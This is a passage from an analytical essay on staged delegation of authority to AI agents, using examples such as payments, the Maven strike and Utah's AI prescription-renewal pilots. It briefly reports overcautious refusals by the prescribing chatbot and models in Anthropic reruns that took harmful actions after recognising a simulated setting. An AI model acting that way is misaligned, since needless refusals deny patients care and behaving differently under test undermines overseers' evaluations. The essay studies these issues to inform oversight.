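METR's figure also doesn't measure what a payments firm needs to know. A model that succeeds half the time on a 27-hour task may or may not make fewer than one harmful payment in 1,000. Progress has also been slower on work that is hard to score. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said in the article that the weakness on open-ended tasks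 did not surprise him. So the firm can't assume that an agent has become 5.7 times better at the firm's work, or that the agent it is about to switch on is the same as the one it tested nine months ago.

A firm could keep using the old model, but only until the vendor retires it. A better approach is to do the slow parts of the review early, such as the contract and the enforced limits, and test behaviour last, on the version the firm will run.

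### When the barrier falls all at once

Delay can also increase risk. Anthropic's usage data suggested that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If a barrier holds for nine months while agents improve, and then disappears in a day, the organization goes from having no experience with agents to depending fully on a much stronger one. Its staff have never seen how the agent fails or tested the agent's limits and alarms on a real case.

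If one decision removes the barrier for many organizations, they all make this jump at the same time. A legislature could remove it by repealing a requirement for human approval, and the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can remove it across a whole department by granting a waiver. Since many deployers use the same few models, they could then run into the same fault in the same week.

This is an objection to all-or-nothing barriers. An organization that let the agent handle 20 payments a day during the review would be in a much better position at the end.

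### Rivals that don't wait

Competition can make a delay hard to sustain even if everyone would benefit from it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces the work. This can happen without any organization intending it, because each one that keeps people in charge risks losing ground to a competitor that does not.

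Suppose two rival firms must each decide whether to delegate payments now or wait a year for better controls. Delegating now costs a firm £200,000 in avoidable mistakes. If only one firm delegates now, it also takes £300,000 of business from the other.

| | Rival waits | Rival delegates now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | £0 | −£300,000 |
| Firm delegates now | +£100,000 | −£200,000 |

The firm is £100,000 better off delegating now, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both delegate and lose £200,000, although both would have been better off if they had both waited.

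The result depends on who pays for the mistakes. If they cost the firm £350,000 instead of £200,000, it is £50,000 better off waiting whether or not its rival waits, and the same is true for the rival. Liability can therefore protect a useful delay that goodwill alone would not. The danger of losing that delay is greatest when mistakes harm outsiders who can't recover their losses, or appear so late that the manager who chose speed has moved on.

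Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such races happen but consider them specific to particular industries, so they want each industry's regulators to handle them. They also think carelessness is often bad for business, and point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records dropped out while the more careful Waymo expanded. That example is fair for visible accidents on public roads, but less convincing for an agent that wrongly rejects a few more benefit claims each week, because neither customers nor newspapers would easily notice.

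A firm that waits can also copy what worked for its rival and avoid what failed, an advantage the table leaves out. Its value again depends on whether the rival's failures become known.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Military targeting is the hardest case for the idea that delay improves review, because an enemy may use the time too. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed ignored warnings, outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI.

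Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by November 26, so outsiders cannot tell how much the AI contributed.

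A pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours doesn't by itself prove that people approved strikes without looking. That is one target every 86 seconds on average, but 50 teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each.

Whether more time would have helped also depends on which of the reported causes was at work. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer with an extra hour could have prevented the strike by getting a recent image of the building, but not by rereading the same file. If officers ignored a warning, they might still have ignored it with more time. If people trusted the system's output too much, a longer pause would have helped only if somebody had used it to look for contrary evidence.

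### Authority in stages

Staged authority means widening an agent's permissions one step at a time, after someone checks its record at the previous step. This also takes time, but meanwhile the firm learns how this agent does this job. The firm can start immediately, so it avoids most of the drawbacks of a blanket delay.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, gives the idea a mathematical form. The organization has a recommendation from the AI and another from a method it has already validated, and it acts on a weighted average:

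action = w × AI recommendation + (1 − w) × validated recommendation.

The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures the AI's authority. If the AI would put 60% of a fund into shares, the validated method gives 40%, and w is 0.25, the fund puts in 45%. The organization raises w as outside evidence of the AI's reliability accumulates and lowers it as that evidence worsens or the stakes rise. The AI's stated confidence has little effect on w.

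Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulations. The adaptive policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or already good. When the AI was persistently poor, the best policy was to fall back on the validated method at once. The results come from simulations and replayed market data, not from organizations, and they apply most directly to decisions that can be averaged. An organization can't express partial trust in an agent by paying 45% of an invoice, so for payments the equivalent of w is the share of cases the agent handles alone, or the largest amount it may pay.

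### Utah's prescription renewals

The most detailed public example of staged authority comes from medicine. State and federal laws in the United States limit prescribing to licensed professionals. A Utah programme lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI services. In January 2026, the state launched a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions.

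The chatbot may renew an existing prescription from a licensed clinician for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, such as opioids. It covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor.

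The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, reduces doctors' checks as the number of patients grows. The state later agreed to a second pilot, limited to psychiatric drugs, with another company, Legion. The Utah Department of Commerce describes similar stages for that pilot, with one important addition.

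| Stage | Doctors' checks | Pass mark for Doctronic | Pass mark for Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | None stated | Over 98% agreement |
| Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | None stated | Over 99% agreement |
| After that | A monthly sample, 5–10% for Doctronic | None stated | None stated |

Doctronic's stages are measured in patients and Legion's in requests. Other accounts describe Doctronic's stages differently. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors check the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage. If the first stage instead covers 250 patients across 190 drugs, doctors would see little more than one patient per drug. In the second stage, checking 10%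 of 1,000 patients would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000.

Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic has to protect the state against claims. The state's licensing division agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Doctronic said at launch that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI. This coverage makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, which matters because insurers are excluding AI. The coverage doesn't show that the renewals are safe, since the insurer had no record of them when it set the price.

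### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two approved the renewal. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew overly cautious.

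The 97% figure is biased upward because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, and so could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. A fairer method would also send a second doctor a random sample of the cases the first had approved. Both 91% and 97% would fall short of the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, though a request for more information is milder than a finding that the AI was wrong. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review.

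After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Because a doctor had to authorize every renewal, this is reassuring about the AI and a doctor together but much weaker evidence about the AI alone. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, although the office thinks ordinary users are unlikely to be harmed. The office had left assessing benefits to later stages and did not yet have robust evidence of them.

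In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) first complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and eleven of its members called for a halt. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a good answer for the first stage, but the board was worried about later stages, when no doctor would review refills beforehand. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

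Alan Smith, who chairs the board, gave a medical reason in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). Patients' conditions often change within six months, and the list of drugs included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania said Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic's earlier study had compared its diagnoses with doctors' in 500 online consultations, which is a different task from refilling prescriptions. The state has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, thinks the system has so far been too cautious.

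The American College of Physicians objects that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself establish safety. The experiments on approval fatigue show why this is right. A doctor who approves nearly everything will agree with the system whether it is good or bad. Utah could test its reviewers by planting unsafe renewals among the ones they check.

Doctronic was still in the first stage about seven months after the launch, but in October the state approved three more pilots. One lets an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The others cover refills and care plans for pelvic-floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). This time the state brought in outside evaluators, a clear improvement (Stevens,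 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). But the state would have learned little about first prescriptions from Doctronic's first-stage results, because a first prescription requires a diagnosis and a renewal does not.

### Singapore's more general advice

IMDA's framework for agents also recommends a gradual rollout. A deployer can start with trained users, a short list of approved tools and internal systems where mistakes matter less, then extend each of these separately. The deployer should keep monitoring and testing the agent afterwards. This approach is more flexible than Utah's and fits far more kinds of work. For example, a firm could let an agent make larger payments without letting it add suppliers.

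The drawback of that flexibility is that IMDA lets the deployer choose how many cases to check and what result would justify the next step. The framework is voluntary, so a manager under pressure can declare a stage complete after two weeks without problems. Utah's first agreement allowed the same thing because it set the number of patients but no pass mark. Legion's agreement prevents this for the first two stages.

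### What makes a stage informative

Legion's pass marks, which are fixed in advance, are good at stopping a mediocre system but can't rule out rare disasters. To pass the first stage of 250 renewal requests, a system can disagree with the doctors at most four times. A system with a true disagreement rate of 1% would pass about 89% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% only about 13% of the time. The next stage allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, so a system with a rate of 2% would have about one chance in 200 of passing. Even if none of the 1,250 renewals caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 400.

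Fixing the sample and the pass mark beforehand matters because a manager who can stop at any time will tend to stop after a good week. The pass mark also has to be based on a good measure. Agreement with a tired reviewer is a poor one, and the absence of complaints is worse if victims don't know they were harmed.

Suppose the payments firm fears that the agent might make one harmful payment in 100 instead of one in 1,000. Harmful payments come to light only when suppliers complain, 20 working days later. If the firm hands over all 1,000 daily payments at once, a faulty agent will make 200 harmful ones, costing £2 million, before the first complaint arrives. The firm could instead run a stage of 1,000 payments in total, then switch the agent off and wait 20 working days. It would decide beforehand to grant no further authority if five or more payments proved harmful.

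A faulty agent would make about ten harmful payments and fail this test 97% of the time, while a sound one would make about one and fail less than 1% of the time. The pause costs £40,000 in lost earnings and cuts the likely damage from a faulty agent from £2 million to £100,000, so it pays if the chance of a fault is above about 2%. The firm still waits a month but learns far more than it would from nine months with the agent switched off.

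Letting an agent make real payments under a low limit also gives better evidence of how it will behave than a simulation does. In Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The reruns therefore don't show how the models would behave if they believed the systems were real. A trial with real payments avoids that doubt, but a fraudster may ignore the agent while it can pay only £500 and attack once the limit reaches £50,000. The firm therefore needs a new test each time it raises the limit.

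A stage is useful only if the organization can go back. Utah's office can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason, and patients would then return to their doctors, who still know how to renew a prescription. The payments firm can go back only if some of its clerks still pay suppliers by hand. The early stages should also cover the actions that are easiest to undo.

Some questions take too long to settle in stages. The payments agent in the original example stops being profitable if harmful payments rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000. If the agent's true rate is 1 in 1,000, the firm would need about 175,000 payments, or 175 working days, to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.2 in 1,000. The vendor may well replace the model before then. The firm can repeat the short test for serious faults every time the model changes, and keep a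 running count of losses from other faults.
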